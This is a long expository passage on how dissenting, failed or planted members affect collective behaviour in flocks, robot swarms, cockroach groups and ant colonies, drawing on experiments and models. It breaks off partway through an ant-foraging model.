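Bera and Sood (2020), in *Motile dissenters disrupt the flocking of active granular matter*, wrote that no experiment had yet tested how dissenters affect flocking. They placed a single layer of tapered brass rods, each a few millimetres long, in a shallow cell under a glass lid. A shaker vibrated the cell 200 times a second, and the taper turned the vibration into horizontal motion. The rods have no senses or program, so their shape takes the place of a local rule. Rods 4.5 millimetres long that narrow in two steps formed a flock once they covered about 13% of the floor. Shorter rods that narrow in one step did not flock at any density, and these served as the dissenters.

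As the share of dissenters rose, order declined steadily and disappeared at about 30%. The fluctuations peaked at about 5%, where order had fallen to roughly half its maximum. In the simulations, they peaked at 1%. As in the simulations, the effect depended on the share of dissenters, not on how densely the rods covered the floor.

The experiment confirms that a minority of non-aligners can prevent a physical flock from forming, but it differs from the simulation. Bera and Sood mixed the two kinds of rod from the start, so they did not test whether an existing flock would break up. That would have meant stopping the shaker and swapping rods by hand without disturbing the others, which they judged too laborious. Their dissenters also travelled poorly, mostly jittering when alone, while a lone aligner moved forward at about 1 centimetre per second. If dissenters do harm by moving persistently,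 this could partly explain why the rods' peak came at a higher share of dissenters, although the small cell may matter too. Bera and Sood call their crossover point only indicative.

### Flocks that hold together

Nothing draws the disks and rods together. Birds and fish, like Reynolds's boids, stay close to each other, and this changes the result considerably. In *Self-organized sorting limits behavioral variability in swarms*, Copenhagen, Quint and Gopinathan (2016) simulated agents that aligned with their neighbours and tried to keep a preferred distance from them. Non-aligners only tried to keep the preferred distance.

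When the attraction was strong enough to lock every agent into its place in the group, the flock kept moving as long as fewer than about half of its members were non-aligners. Above that share, it stayed together but stalled, with its members pulling in different directions.

The figure of one half depends on how far agents can see compared with how far they move between course corrections. When they could see 67 times as far as they moved between corrections, the flock tolerated 20 or 30% non-aligners. At 100 times as far, it tolerated about half, and at 200 times, it tolerated 75 or 80%. Agents that correct their course often, relative to their spacing, can repair small deviations before they grow. A designer could therefore make a robot flock more tolerant by spacing the robots farther apart, slowing them down or having them react more quickly.

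With weaker attraction, a flock can shed its non-aligners. Copenhagen and colleagues began with a stalled group of 100 agents, 80 of them non-aligners, and reduced the attraction to a tenth of its strength. The non-aligners tended to move sideways relative to their neighbours, so they drifted to the flanks and rear and fell behind. The group broke up into small clusters, and those with enough aligners began to move. The moving clusters kept about as many non-aligners as they could while still moving, which at this setting was half of their members. The 20 aligners would therefore take about 20 non-aligners with them and leave 60 behind. Losing most of its members to regain motion might suit a herd, but not an operator who needs all 100 robots to arrive. If the attraction is too weak, even the moving clusters start to fall apart.

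Attraction may not be the only reason the tolerable share of dissenters rises from 1% to 50% between the two models, because their dissenters also behave differently. In the model by Yllanes and colleagues, dissenters have their own headings and wander through the flock, constantly meeting new aligners. In the model by Copenhagen and colleagues, non-aligners have no preferred direction and, under strong attraction, never change neighbours. A group with fixed neighbours might tolerate fewer non-aligners if they persistently pulled in their own directions.

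The attraction between members can also change. Copenhagen and colleagues cite locust swarms in which a parasite suppresses the scents that draw the insects together, and the locusts return to solitary behaviour.

### Steering a flock

Members that stop aligning can disrupt a flock without agreeing on a direction, knowing where the others are or staying in any particular place. Steering a flock in a chosen direction while keeping it together takes more care, even though the flock has no preferred direction.

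Han and colleagues call their approach soft control, because the operator leaves every ordinary agent's rule alone and adds one agent to the group. The others treat it as one of their own, so they call it a shill. One use they had in mind was driving birds away from airports. In their version of the Vicsek model, without errors, all agents start with headings between 0 and 180 degrees, and the goal is to turn everyone to 180. At each step the shill does two things:

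1. It jumps to the position of the agent whose heading is farthest from the goal.
2. It takes a heading a fixed angle closer to the goal than that agent's, or the goal heading itself once the agent is within that angle of it.

The shill doesn't point at the goal from the start because averaging would keep it from turning the flock. If an agent and its neighbours all head towards 0 degrees, a shill heading towards 180 degrees shortens the sum of their heading vectors without changing its direction. A shill heading towards 90 degrees does turn the sum, but only slightly when the agent has many neighbours. With 50 agents all heading the same way and all within its range, the shill turns them by about 1.1 degrees in one step.

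Han and colleagues proved that this always works under their assumptions. No agent's new heading can be farther from the goal than the current farthest heading, because each new heading is an average of headings at least that close. As long as there is a gap between the farthest heading and the goal, it shrinks by at least some minimum amount over any n steps, where n is the number of agents, so it tends to zero. They also simulated one shill turning 50 agents.

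One shill among 50 is about 2% of the group, close to the share of dissenters that disrupts a flock. The comparison overstates the shill's effectiveness, though, because it can jump any distance in a single step and knows every agent's position and heading, and the ordinary agents never make errors. Genter, Zhang and Stone (2015), in *Determining Placements of Influencing Agents in a Flock*, ruled out such jumps and studied where to place a few controllable members. They simulated groups of 10 to 50 with one to five influencing agents, in open space where an agent that strayed might never rejoin the group. At every step, each influencing agent evaluated 50 possible headings and chose the one that would turn its neighbours most effectively.

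Fewest members got lost when Genter and colleagues placed the influencing agents so that as many ordinary agents as possible were connected to one through a chain of neighbours. This advantage was clear in small, sparse groups. In a group of ten with five influencing agents, no members got lost. Placement also mattered in simulations by Tiwari and colleagues, described in *Hierarchical Heuristic Learning towards Efficient Norm Emergence* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018), where leaders in the middle or on the edge of a robot swarm steered it better than leaders at the front.

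Influencing agents can disrupt a flock while moving into position. In work by Genter and colleagues, influencing agents that started at one corner and flew in at the flock's speed usually lost almost all of the flock, because the ordinary agents copied their heading on the way in and moved off ahead of them. They lost fewer members when they stayed where they were and began steering at once. Faster influencing agents did better than those that matched the flock's speed, because they spent less time misleading the flock before reaching their positions.

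Fu, Wang and colleagues (2018) found in *Influencing Flock Formation in Low-Density Settings* that steering methods from crowded simulations could fail in sparse ones. They added 50 influencing agents to 300 ordinary ones in a large space where encounters were rare. Agents that calculated the most effective heading at each step did worse than agents that simply faced the goal. A calculating agent often had to point well away from its neighbours' course to turn them, so it left the group before they had finished turning and, being no faster, could not catch up.

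The best method in this setting was for the influencing agents to follow the flock as ordinary members until enough others had gathered around them, and only then turn to a common heading. Their starting positions made almost no difference, because even a well-placed agent rarely had more than one neighbour at first. Starting positions mattered a good deal when Fu and colleagues released a herd into open space, where its members could escape through gaps between the influencing agents. In preliminary tests in crowded spaces, following first was less effective than the older methods. The best way to steer a flock therefore depends on its density, which hardly affects the share of dissenters needed to break it up.

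Steering is also harder to notice, because V measures agreement and not direction, so it can stay near 1 while a flock heads for the wrong place. The heading of a free flock wanders as its members' errors slowly turn it, and Fava used this to distinguish a free flock from a directed one. In simulations of more than 100,000 agents, a pull in one direction with a hundredth of the weight of a single neighbour stopped the wandering. The difference was obvious after 10,000 steps but hard to detect within the first 1,000, and a weaker pull takes longer to detect. Fava's pull acted on every agent, so the time needed might be quite different for a flock with a few influencing agents.

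## Robot swarms held back by members with failed motors

In the simulated flocks, fixed obstacles did less damage than moving dissenters because the flock soon passed them. Robots that try to stay close to their neighbours cannot so easily leave one behind when it breaks down. Bjerknes and Winfield (2012), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, deliberately caused faults in a swarm of ten real robots. A robot whose motors had failed delayed the others far more than one that had failed completely.

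### Reaching a beacon that no robot can locate

The robots were e-pucks, small two-wheeled machines designed for teaching, and their task was to travel together to an infrared beacon. Each had a ring of eight infrared sensors and a set of emitters that flashed 80 times a second, so that robots could recognise one another. They drove forward by default and followed three rules:

1. Turn away from any robot or obstacle that comes too close.
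2. After 2.5 seconds without having to avoid anything, turn towards the centre of the nearby robots, judging by the directions of their flashes.
3. Keep slightly farther from other robots when the beacon is in view than when another robot blocks it.

The first two rules hold the group together. A robot that strays has nothing to avoid, so its 2.5-second timer runs out and it turns back. Neither rule refers to the beacon, and a robot can sense only whether the beacon's light reaches it, not where the light comes from.

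The third rule makes the group drift towards the beacon. Hamann (2012) explains in *Towards Swarm Calculus* that when an illuminated robot and a shadowed one approach each other, the illuminated robot reacts at a greater distance, so it turns away first while the shadowed one keeps going. The shadowed robot tends to be on the side away from the beacon, so this turn usually takes the illuminated robot closer to the beacon. The second rule then brings the others along. Repeated encounters move the whole group, at an average of 12.4 centimetres a minute for ten e-pucks.

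Bjerknes and Winfield found that robots following these rules reach the beacon only in groups of five or more. They chose the task because this behaviour exists only through interaction, and they wanted to see how faults affect such behaviour.

### Three kinds of failure

A robot that loses all power stops moving and flashing. The others avoid it as they would any obstacle, and it does serious harm only if too few working robots remain.

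A robot whose infrared sensors fail can no longer find the group and may wander off, becoming a moving obstacle. Bjerknes and Winfield thought this unlikely because each robot had eight sensors. They report, without giving times, that sensor failures slowed the swarm but that all of it still reached the beacon.

When only the motors fail, the robot stands still but keeps flashing. If only one motor fails, the robot turns on the spot, which has the same effect. This kind of failure was by far the worst of the three.

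Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, had already predicted this for an earlier version of the swarm, whose robots used radio to stay together. They assessed how six possible faults would each affect five group behaviours, such as staying together, avoiding obstacles and surrounding a beacon. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor effect and six had a serious one. In all six serious cases, an immobile robot that was still in radio contact anchored the swarm. Total failure of a robot was the least serious fault for the group.

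All six serious cases involved behaviours that require the swarm to move. When the swarm only had to stay together, a robot with failed motors performed as well as any other.

### How a half-working robot anchors the others

The anchoring works as follows:

1. A robot's motors fail, but it continues to flash, so its neighbours still treat it as part of the group.
2. The group drifts towards the beacon, and the failed robot ends up at the rear.
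3. The healthy robots nearest to it turn towards the centre of the flashes they detect. Because some of these flashes come from the failed robot, they turn back.
4. These robots flash too, so by hanging back they draw back the robots ahead of them, including some that cannot detect the failed robot.
5. The group gets away only if its drift towards the beacon is stronger than this pull. Healthy robots close to the failed one may stay behind and circle it.

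A dead robot doesn't start this process because it doesn't flash, but a lamp flashing at the right rate would presumably anchor the swarm too.

Whether a dead robot does less harm than a half-working one depends on how robots recognise each other. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, simulated robots the size of young locusts that judged distances to their neighbours by sight. A stalled robot looks like any other neighbour even if its electronics are dead, so total failure could hold this swarm back too. When eight of 40 robots stopped, the other 32 failed to settle on a common direction. The robots did much better when they paused now and then to check which neighbours were moving.

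### The trials with ten robots

Bjerknes and Winfield ran ten trials of each case and measured what they call the self-repair time, which runs from the failure until the last robot still travelling with the group gets clear of the failed one. The swarm repairs itself only by leaving the failed robot behind. The baseline is the time the swarm would take to pass a failed robot that did not slow it down.

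| Failure | Mean self-repair time (seconds) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 328 | 174 |
| One robot without power | 387 | 132 |
| Two robots without power | 453 | 172 |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 | 417 |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 | not given |

One dead robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, a difference that could be due to chance in ten trials. The delay was more than nine minutes with one robot whose motors had failed, which is hard to explain by chance even though the times varied widely.

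With two motor failures, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten trials. The mean time of 1,279 seconds presumably covers only those six and, if so, understates the harm. Even in the successful trials, as many as three healthy robots stayed behind with the two failed ones, so as few as half of the robots may have arrived.

### Why adding robots can lower reliability

Adding spare robots seems an obvious protection against failures. To test this idea, Bjerknes and Winfield used a standard engineering formula for a system of N parts that needs at least k of them to work:

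R = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = N

R is the reliability, the probability that at least k robots are still working after time t. C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N, and p is the probability that any one robot is still working, which is e^(−t/M), where M is the average time before a robot fails. They set M to eight hours, a figure from a two-year study of 13 robots from three manufacturers, but suspected that e-pucks fail more often.

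The first calculation used k = 5, the smallest number of robots that can find the beacon. On that assumption, the reliability of a ten-robot swarm starts to fall quickly after about 100 minutes, by which time the swarm has travelled about 12 metres. With k fixed at 5, adding robots can only increase reliability.

But this version leaves out the anchoring, so Bjerknes and Winfield changed two inputs. First, they set k to 90% of N, because a swarm of ten always got away from one member with failed motors but not always from two. Second, they set t to the self-repair time. A swarm's width grows as √N, and its speed, according to their earlier measurements, falls as 1/√N. A robot may fail anywhere in the swarm, so on average the others must travel half the swarm's width to leave it behind. Dividing that distance by the speed gives a time proportional to N. Ten robots needed 879 seconds, so N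 robots need 87.9 × N seconds.

For ten robots, p is e^(−879/28,800), or about 0.970, since eight hours is 28,800 seconds. The swarm can tolerate one failure, so its reliability is the probability of no failures plus the probability of exactly one:

R = 0.970¹⁰ + 10 × 0.970⁹ × 0.030 ≈ 0.74 + 0.23 = 0.97

The same calculation for larger swarms gives lower values:

| Robots | Self-repair time | Expected failures in that time | Failures tolerated | Reliability |
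|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |

A group of 40 robots can tolerate four times as many failures as a group of ten, but it should have about 15 times as many on average. It has four times as many robots that can fail, and each has four times as long to fail before the group gets clear. If 40 robots could get clear in the 879 seconds that ten need, the formula would give a reliability of 0.99. The slower escape lowers reliability by more than the spare robots raise it.

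Reliability also depends on the kind of failure. If every failure were a total loss of power, with a self-repair time based on the 387 seconds from the trials, a swarm of 40 robots would have a reliability of about 0.94. According to Bjerknes and Winfield, raising the robots' average time to failure from eight hours to 24 also increases the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 from about 20 robots to about 70.

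These figures are rough. All the trials used ten robots, and nobody knows whether a swarm of 40 would stall at the same share of failures. Four anchors scattered through a large swarm might have a weaker or stronger pull than two close together in a small one. The calculation also treats every failure as a motor failure and assumes the delay from anchoring grows in the same way as the time needed to drive past. Bjerknes and Winfield call 90% a conservative estimate and admit it may not hold for larger swarms.

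The relation between size and speed may not be general either. Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023), in *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, report simulations of a closely related swarm, with 800 runs for each size from two to 40 robots. Speed rose with size up to about 15 robots, whereas the e-puck formula predicts a fall. From that size on, some runs went well, but in others the robots spent so much time avoiding each other that the group hardly moved. None of these robots was faulty, so a swarm can stall without a failed robot anchoring it. The result does support the wider point that larger swarms can be less dependable.

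Winfield and Nembrini had earlier tried a cruder model in which a single motor failure makes the whole swarm fail. With one set of failure rates, the most reliable swarm size was three or four robots, which is fewer than the number of e-pucks needed to find the beacon. They attached a "health warning" to this result.

### What remains of the claim that swarms are robust

In 2012, Bjerknes and Winfield wrote that it was not safe to assume that a swarm is robust. Researchers often call swarms robust by default because they have no leader to lose and many interchangeable members. Winfield and Nembrini had concluded in 2005 that swarms were robust, apart from the problem of partial failures. Bjerknes and Winfield pointed out that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim, and their counterexample refutes the claim that all swarms are robust.

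The claim holds up much better for robots that work independently. *Anticipating Degradation* (O'Keeffe, 2025) simulated robots that collected items and carried them back to a base. In an open arena where each robot had access to its own position, ten healthy robots typically collected 10 items each in 15 minutes. When the motors of six robots wore out, the failures did little to hinder the other four, which collected 11 each.

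Faulty robots held back healthy ones when the robots depended on one another. In another version, robots navigated by a chain of neighbours leading back to the base, so a robot with failing sensors could strand those farther along the chain. With six such robots out of ten, the healthy ones collected only 5 items each instead of 10.

Since a dead e-puck did so little harm, the simplest way to stop anchoring is to switch off any robot whose motors fail. O'Keeffe agrees that this works, but his simulations show that the shut-down robots can become obstacles. They blocked narrow corridors. They also formed clusters in the open, because robots steering around a dead one spent longer near it and were more likely to break down there. Sending in replacements made the obstruction worse, since they could fail too.

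Robots that simply stop can also make a large group a poor choice if they stop often enough. In simulations of robots covering an area, *Split over n resource sharing problem* (2026) reports that groups of 1,000 beat a single robot at low failure rates, but at higher rates the single robot beat groups of every size. The comparison favours the single robot because the simulations assume it never fails.

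Tests of fault tolerance can miss anchoring. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), for example, failed robots take no further part in motion or the task. Such a test shows whether a swarm can manage with fewer members, but not whether it can get away from a failed member that is still signalling.

### An immune response for robot swarms

Winfield and Nembrini suggested that healthy robots could identify a partly failed neighbour and isolate it, as an immune system isolates infected cells. Timmis, Ismail, Bjerknes and Winfield later developed a version of this idea in *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems* (2016). They based it on the granuloma, a structure in which immune cells surround infected ones and stop the infection from spreading.

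One cause of motor failure is a battery with too little charge to turn the wheels but enough to send signals. In a test, four real e-pucks with draining batteries kept signalling for roughly 26 to 30 minutes after their wheels had stopped.

In the scheme, a failing robot signals how much energy it needs. The nearest healthy robot comes alongside and shares some of its own, and others join if needed until the failed robot has enough to move again. The failed robot and its donors show a green light. Robots that see the light treat the group as obstacles and carry on towards the beacon, so the failed robot no longer holds the swarm in place.

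Timmis and colleagues compared this scheme with the ordinary swarm and with two simpler schemes, in which either one donor or three donors helped each failed robot. They simulated ten robots, made between one and five of them fail at 100 seconds, and ran each case ten times. A swarm succeeded if its centre came within 5 centimetres of the beacon in 1,000 seconds. These were the approximate arrival times in seconds:

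| Failed robots | No repair | One donor | Three donors | Granuloma scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| 2 | 850 | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| 3 | never | never | never | 850 |
| 4 or 5 | never | never | never | 950 to 1,000 |

With one or two failures, the granuloma scheme was hardly better than the simpler ones. With three or more, it was the only scheme that got the swarm to the beacon. A single donor gave away so much energy that it could fail too, while three donors per robot got in each other's way.

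The simulated swarm was also less fragile than the real one. Without any repair, it got away from two failed robots, whereas the real e-pucks did so in only six of ten trials. The scheme might therefore work less well on real robots, and Timmis and colleagues left tests on them for future work. O'Keeffe notes that current robots generally cannot repair one another in the field. All the simulations used ten robots, so they do not test whether the scheme would stop reliability from falling as a swarm grows.

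Recharging cannot fix a broken motor or free a jammed wheel. Isolation could still help, but the failed robot would have to detect its own failure and signal it to the others. A robot that wrongly registers itself as moving would not send the signal, and neither would one that an attacker had stopped.

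## Cockroach groups that follow robots to the less preferred shelter

In the cases so far, researchers had built or programmed every member of the swarm. In *Social Integration of Robots in Groups of Cockroaches to Control Self-organized Choices*, Halloy, Sempo and colleagues (2007) worked with live insects, whose rules they could not rewrite. They put 12 cockroaches with four small robots programmed to prefer lighter shelters, although cockroaches prefer darker ones. When these groups made a clear choice, they chose the lighter shelter more than half the time.

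Halloy said in Time's *Robotic Roaches Do the Trick* that one alternative would have been to breed mutants "with abnormal behavior", but his team had no way to do so.

### How cockroaches settle under one shelter

American cockroaches explore at night and rest together in dark places by day. Halloy and colleagues released adult males into a circular arena 1 metre across with two shelters. Each shelter was a plastic disc 15 centimetres wide, hung 3 centimetres above the floor and covered with red film that controlled how dark it was underneath. Each had room for about 30 insects, so a group of 16 could fit under either one.

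The insects have no leader and do not compare the shelters. A cockroach wanders until it finds one, rests there for a while, then leaves. It stays longer if the shelter is dark, and much longer if it has company. In young German cockroaches, a related species, this tendency to stay longer in company is enough to explain how a group ends up in one place, according to *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*.

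The model has three equations for the cockroaches under shelter i:

- Change in their number per second = Rᵢxₑ − Qᵢxᵢ
- Rate of entering: Rᵢ = μ(1 − (xᵢ + ωrᵢ)/S)
- Rate of leaving: Qᵢ = θᵢ / (1 + ρ((xᵢ + βrᵢ)/S)²)

Here xᵢ and rᵢ are the numbers of cockroaches and robots under the shelter, and xₑ is the number of cockroaches outside. The researchers estimated the other values from experiments:

- μ is the rate at which a wandering insect finds and enters an empty shelter. It is 0.0027 per second, or about once in six minutes, for dark and light shelters alike.
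- S is the shelter's capacity, 30 insects, and ω is 2 because a robot takes up the space of two insects.
- θᵢ is the rate at which an insect would leave if company had no effect. It is 0.44 per second for a dark shelter and 0.544 for a light one.
- ρ is the strength of the effect of company, 4,193.
- β is how much a robot counts as company. A value of 1 makes it equal to a cockroach.

Because of the square, doubling the number under a shelter makes each insect up to four times less likely to leave. Suppose that eight cockroaches are under the two shelters and there are no robots. The average stay is 1/Qᵢ, which gives these values:

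| Insects under dark shelter | Insects under light shelter | Average stay in the dark (seconds) | Average stay in the light (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 172 | 139 |
| 5 | 3 | 267 | 79 |
| 6 | 2 | 383 | 36 |
| 3 | 5 | 98 | 216 |

When both shelters hold equal numbers, an insect stays only 24% longer in the dark shelter than in the light one. This small difference makes the light shelter lose insects slightly faster. Once the dark shelter holds five insects and the light one three, an insect stays more than three times as long in the dark shelter, and at six and two, it stays more than ten times as long. Wandering insects find both shelters at similar rates, so the group grows in the shelter where insects stay longer, and the larger group makes each insect stay even longer.

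The last row of the table shows that a small lead in numbers can outweigh the insects' preference for darkness. If chance puts five insects in the lighter shelter and three in the darker one, the group will probably settle in the lighter one.

Lone cockroaches hardly show the preference. Canonge, Deneubourg and Sempo (2011), in *Group Living Enhances Individual Resources Discrimination*, tested 32 lone insects of the same species with a similar pair of shelters. After three hours, fewer than 22% were under either shelter, with no significant preference for the darker one. Groups of 30 chose the darker shelter in 76% of trials and never chose the lighter one.

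### Robots that smelled like cockroaches

The robots looked like matchboxes on wheels and covered about twice the area of a cockroach. Their smell mattered more than their shape, because American cockroaches recognise one another by a blend of hydrocarbons on their bodies. Halloy and colleagues extracted the blend from males, soaked filter paper in it until the paper carried the same concentration as a live insect, and wrapped the robots in the paper.

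In a test of chance encounters, a cockroach spent an average of 9.5 seconds in contact with another cockroach, 7.5 seconds with a scented robot and 2.5 seconds with an unscented one. The difference between the first two averages was not statistically significant. Halloy explained in Scientific American's *Robotic Roaches Mess with Real Bugs' Minds* that the insects avoided robots without the scent.

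The robots also had to behave like members of the group. They explored on their own and sensed how dark a shelter was. Their rule for leaving a shelter had the same form as the insects' rule, so they stayed longer when they had company.

Halloy and colleagues first gave the robots the insects' preference for darkness and offered each group two identical dark shelters. Every group had 16 members, either all cockroaches or 12 cockroaches and four robots, and each kind of group had 30 three-hour trials. A group made a clear choice if it split between the shelters more unevenly than random individual choices were likely to produce. The mixed groups chose clearly in 28 trials and the groups without robots in 20. In the mixed groups, 75% of the cockroaches and 85% of the robots gathered under the same shelter.

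### Reversing the robots' preference

In the main experiment, one shelter was lit at 100 lux and the other at 75, both fairly dim compared with the open arena at about 355 lux. Halloy and colleagues swapped two values in the robots' program, so that θ was now 0.04 per second in the dark and 0.015 in the light, instead of the reverse. The robots sought company as before.

| Result | 16 cockroaches | 12 cockroaches and 4 robots |
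|---|---|---|
| Trials | 30 | 30 |
| Trials with a clear choice | 22 | 22 |
| Darker shelter, as a share of clear choices | 73% | 39% |
| Lighter shelter, as a share of clear choices | 27% | 61% |

Counting all 30 trials, groups chose the lighter shelter six times without robots and 13 or 14 times with them. The count with robots is uncertain because 61% of 22 is not a whole number. The significance test in the paper's supplement fits 13, which would be 59%.

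That test also overstates the evidence because it treats the result for groups without robots as exact, although this too comes from only 22 clear choices. Fisher's exact test, which allows for chance in both sets of trials, gives a probability of about 7% for a difference at least this large if the robots had no effect. The model does support the result, as simulated groups chose the lighter shelter in 11% of the clear choices without robots and 60% with them.

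The model also suggests how four robots could sway 12 insects. A cockroach alone under the darker shelter stays for about 13 seconds on average, but one that joins four robots under the lighter shelter stays for more than three and a half minutes, long enough for others to arrive.

The robots differed from the cockroaches in more than which shelter they preferred. They found shelters more than three times as fast as the insects did. Their preference was also stronger, since a robot stayed 2.7 times as long under the lighter shelter as under the darker one with the same company. Halloy and colleagues do not report a trial in which robots that preferred darkness chose between these two unequal shelters. Such a trial would have separated the effect of the swapped preference from that of replacing four insects with robots, though robots that preferred darkness seem unlikely to draw the group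 to the lighter shelter.

### When the robots followed the insects

In the other 39% of clear choices, the robots ended up under the darker shelter with the cockroaches. The same rule explains this. With the robots' values in the model, a robot stays for just under two minutes when alone under its preferred shelter, but for about 23 minutes under the darker shelter with eight cockroaches. In CORDIS's *'Insbots' shed light on insect decision-making behaviour*, a European Commission account of the project, Halloy attributed both outcomes to social interaction, which could lead robots and insects alike to a shelter they would not have chosen by preference alone.

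A later extension of the cockroach model suggests that a minority like Halloy's robots, which made up 25% of the group, can improve its odds but not guarantee the result. *On self-organised aggregation dynamics in swarms of robots with informed robots* (Firat, Ferrante and colleagues, 2019) adds members that never stop at one of two otherwise equal sites. With values based on earlier cockroach experiments, the group could settle at either site unless these members made up at least about 80% of it.

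In simulated swarms, Firat and colleagues needed far fewer robots that avoided one site to steer the group. When 20 to 30% of the robots did so, more than 90% of the swarm gathered at the other site in every run. They could reproduce this result in the model only by making members find sites much faster, and respond less strongly to the presence of others, than cockroaches do.

Altered members can also have less influence than their share of the group. Calvo Martín, Eeckhout and colleagues used electric shocks to train young cockroaches out of their liking for the smell of peanut butter, then let groups of ten choose between a scented shelter and an unscented one (*Consensus driven by a minority in heterogenous groups of the cockroach*, 2021). Untrained groups settled under the scented shelter in 80% of trials and fully trained groups in 37%. Groups of six trained and four untrained insects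 did so in 64%, so the trained majority moved the result less than halfway from the untrained figure to the fully trained one. In the model that best fitted the results, untrained insects found shelters almost three times as fast as trained ones, so they would tend to arrive early, when a few companions make the most difference.

### Social seeds in a robot swarm

The cockroaches could win over Halloy's robots because those robots responded to company. Stefanec, Szopek and colleagues (2017), in *Robotic oligarchy*, tested altered members that stay where they are whatever the others do. They used ten e-pucks, the same kind of robot as in the beacon experiments, with a rule based on the behaviour of young honeybees:

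1. Drive forward until something is in the way.
2. If it is a wall, turn and drive on.
3. If it is another robot, stop and measure the light. Wait longer the brighter it is, then turn and drive on.

The arena had a bright spot of about 1,000 lux at one end and a dimmer one of about 400 lux at the other. Robots that met at the bright spot waited longer, so more of them gathered there.

A "social seed" is a robot that stands still at the dimmer spot but that others recognise as one of their own. Stefanec and colleagues placed two extra robots at each spot. The two at the bright spot acted only as obstacles, while none, one or both of those at the dimmer spot acted as seeds. Each case had ten runs of ten minutes. These were the median shares of robots in each part of the arena at the end:

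| Social seeds | Dimmer spot | Brighter spot | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 55% | 25% |
| 1 | 20% | 35% | 30% |
| 2 | 35% | 30% | 30% |

Two seeds more than doubled the share of the swarm at the dimmer spot, but they split the swarm instead of moving all of it. The paper's subtitle goes beyond this result in claiming that a few members can control "their whole society". With two seeds, the swarm reached its final split after about two minutes, while an ordinary swarm took about eight minutes to gather at the bright spot. Longer runs are needed to tell whether the split lasts.

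A seed is much like the e-puck that kept flashing after its motors failed, because it cannot move but still counts as a member. It also resembles a stubborn voter, which influences others but never changes its own vote. Stefanec and colleagues call the effect a potential security problem, because an attacker would only have to place a robot in the arena, without needing access to the other robots' programs.

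As with the simulated ants, the effect depends on the kind of alteration. In *Collective decision making in a swarm of robots*, social seeds strongly affected a swarm using the honeybee rule, but extra robots with faulty sensors barely affected it.

### Unaltered insects and the question of harm

In the cockroach experiment, unaltered members of a real animal group acted on a preference that only the altered members, the robots, had. The dissenters in a flock made the others lose their common direction, but the cockroaches remained an orderly group and settled together in the less preferred shelter. The 12 insects still preferred the dark and followed their usual rule for leaving a shelter, so examining them one by one would not have revealed anything wrong.

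The group's choice would not have proved that it contained altered members either. Even without robots, 27% of the clear choices were for the lighter shelter. Groups can also reverse the individual preference. In Calvo Martín, Nicolis and colleagues' *Conflictual influence of humidity during shelter selection of the American cockroach* (2019), lone insects chose the wetter of two shelters and groups chose the drier one, because humidity had conflicting effects on entering and leaving.

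Halloy and colleagues recorded where the insects settled but did not measure whether this harmed them. Light slows cockroaches' growth, according to Canonge and colleagues, but a group that picks the lighter shelter still has the benefits of being together. Three hours at 100 lux instead of 75 may have harmed the insects very little. The same method could kill insects if robots led them into traps, a use that the roboticist Daniela Rus suggested in the CORDIS account, but the experiment did not test this.

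*Parasite-infected sticklebacks increase the risk-taking behaviour of uninfected group members* (Demandt, Saus and colleagues, 2018) reports a more dangerous influence among fish. The parasite is a tapeworm that makes sticklebacks bolder, which helps it reach its next host, a fish-eating bird. The researchers put six fish in a tank and struck at the surface with an artificial beak. When no fish had the parasite, 93% fled to shelter at the bottom. Healthy fish were less likely to flee in groups with four infected members, but not in groups with two. A real bird might have caught some of the healthy fish that stayed near the surface.

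## False trails in ant-like foraging

The robots in the cockroach experiment drew insects to a shelter only while they were under it themselves. Ants that forage by scent can influence one another without meeting, so a misleading mark can keep drawing ants after the ant that laid it has left. A trail can also trap ants even when they all follow their normal rules.

### Ant mills

Army ants are almost blind and depend on scent to stay with their column. If part of a column loses contact with the rest, its trail may close into a loop. The ants then walk in circles, and many may die of exhaustion. Biologists call this an ant mill.

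One ant mill in what is now Guyana was about 370 metres in circumference. The ants were still circling on the second morning, although many had dropped the larvae they were carrying. A small remaining group escaped after an exhausted ant strayed from the loop and others followed its scent.

*Self-organized lane formation and optimized traffic flow in army ants* (Couzin and Franks, 2002) reports that circular mills form when moderate numbers of army ants are in a confined area away from their colony, either in a laboratory or during an exceptionally severe rainstorm. *A unique case of circular milling in ants* (Schneirla, 1944) describes a mill in the open in Panama and compares it with circling in caterpillars and fish.

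Couzin and Franks also simulated how ants in a loop come to walk the same way. They put 50 ants, facing both ways, on a trail whose ends joined. Ants that met head-on turned to avoid a collision. When chance sent slightly more ants one way, those going the other way had more of these encounters and were more likely to turn round, which made the majority larger. This positive feedback worked only at moderate turning speeds. Ants that turned slowly got stuck in traffic, and ants that turned very fast never settled on a direction. Couzin and Franks think the same behaviour helps a colony choose a direction for a raid, so a mill may form when ants follow a useful rule on a closed trail.

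Malíčková, Yates and Boďová (2015), in *A stochastic model of ant trail following with two pheromones*, also saw milling among simulated foragers that all followed the same rules. A robot swarm that copies these rules could do the same, so robots driving in useless circles have not necessarily been tampered with.

Errors in following trails may offer some protection, because an ant that never loses a trail cannot leave a loop. Army ants follow trails very accurately, which suits insects that rely on scent to stay with the swarm. In other species, according to Couzin and Franks, errors may help ants lose a trail and discover new food.

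### A colony that uses two scents

Aswale, López and colleagues (2022), in *Hacking the Colony*, studied what happens when some members lay misleading scent on purpose. Their simulated colony has 1,024 ants, one nest and one source of food. As in the model by Malíčková and colleagues, the ants use two scents:

1. An ant that is looking for food lays home scent and follows food scent.
2. When it finds food, it picks up one piece, starts to lay food scent and follows home scent back.
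3. At the nest it drops the food and sets out again.

The strength of each new mark is

1000 × e^(−λt)

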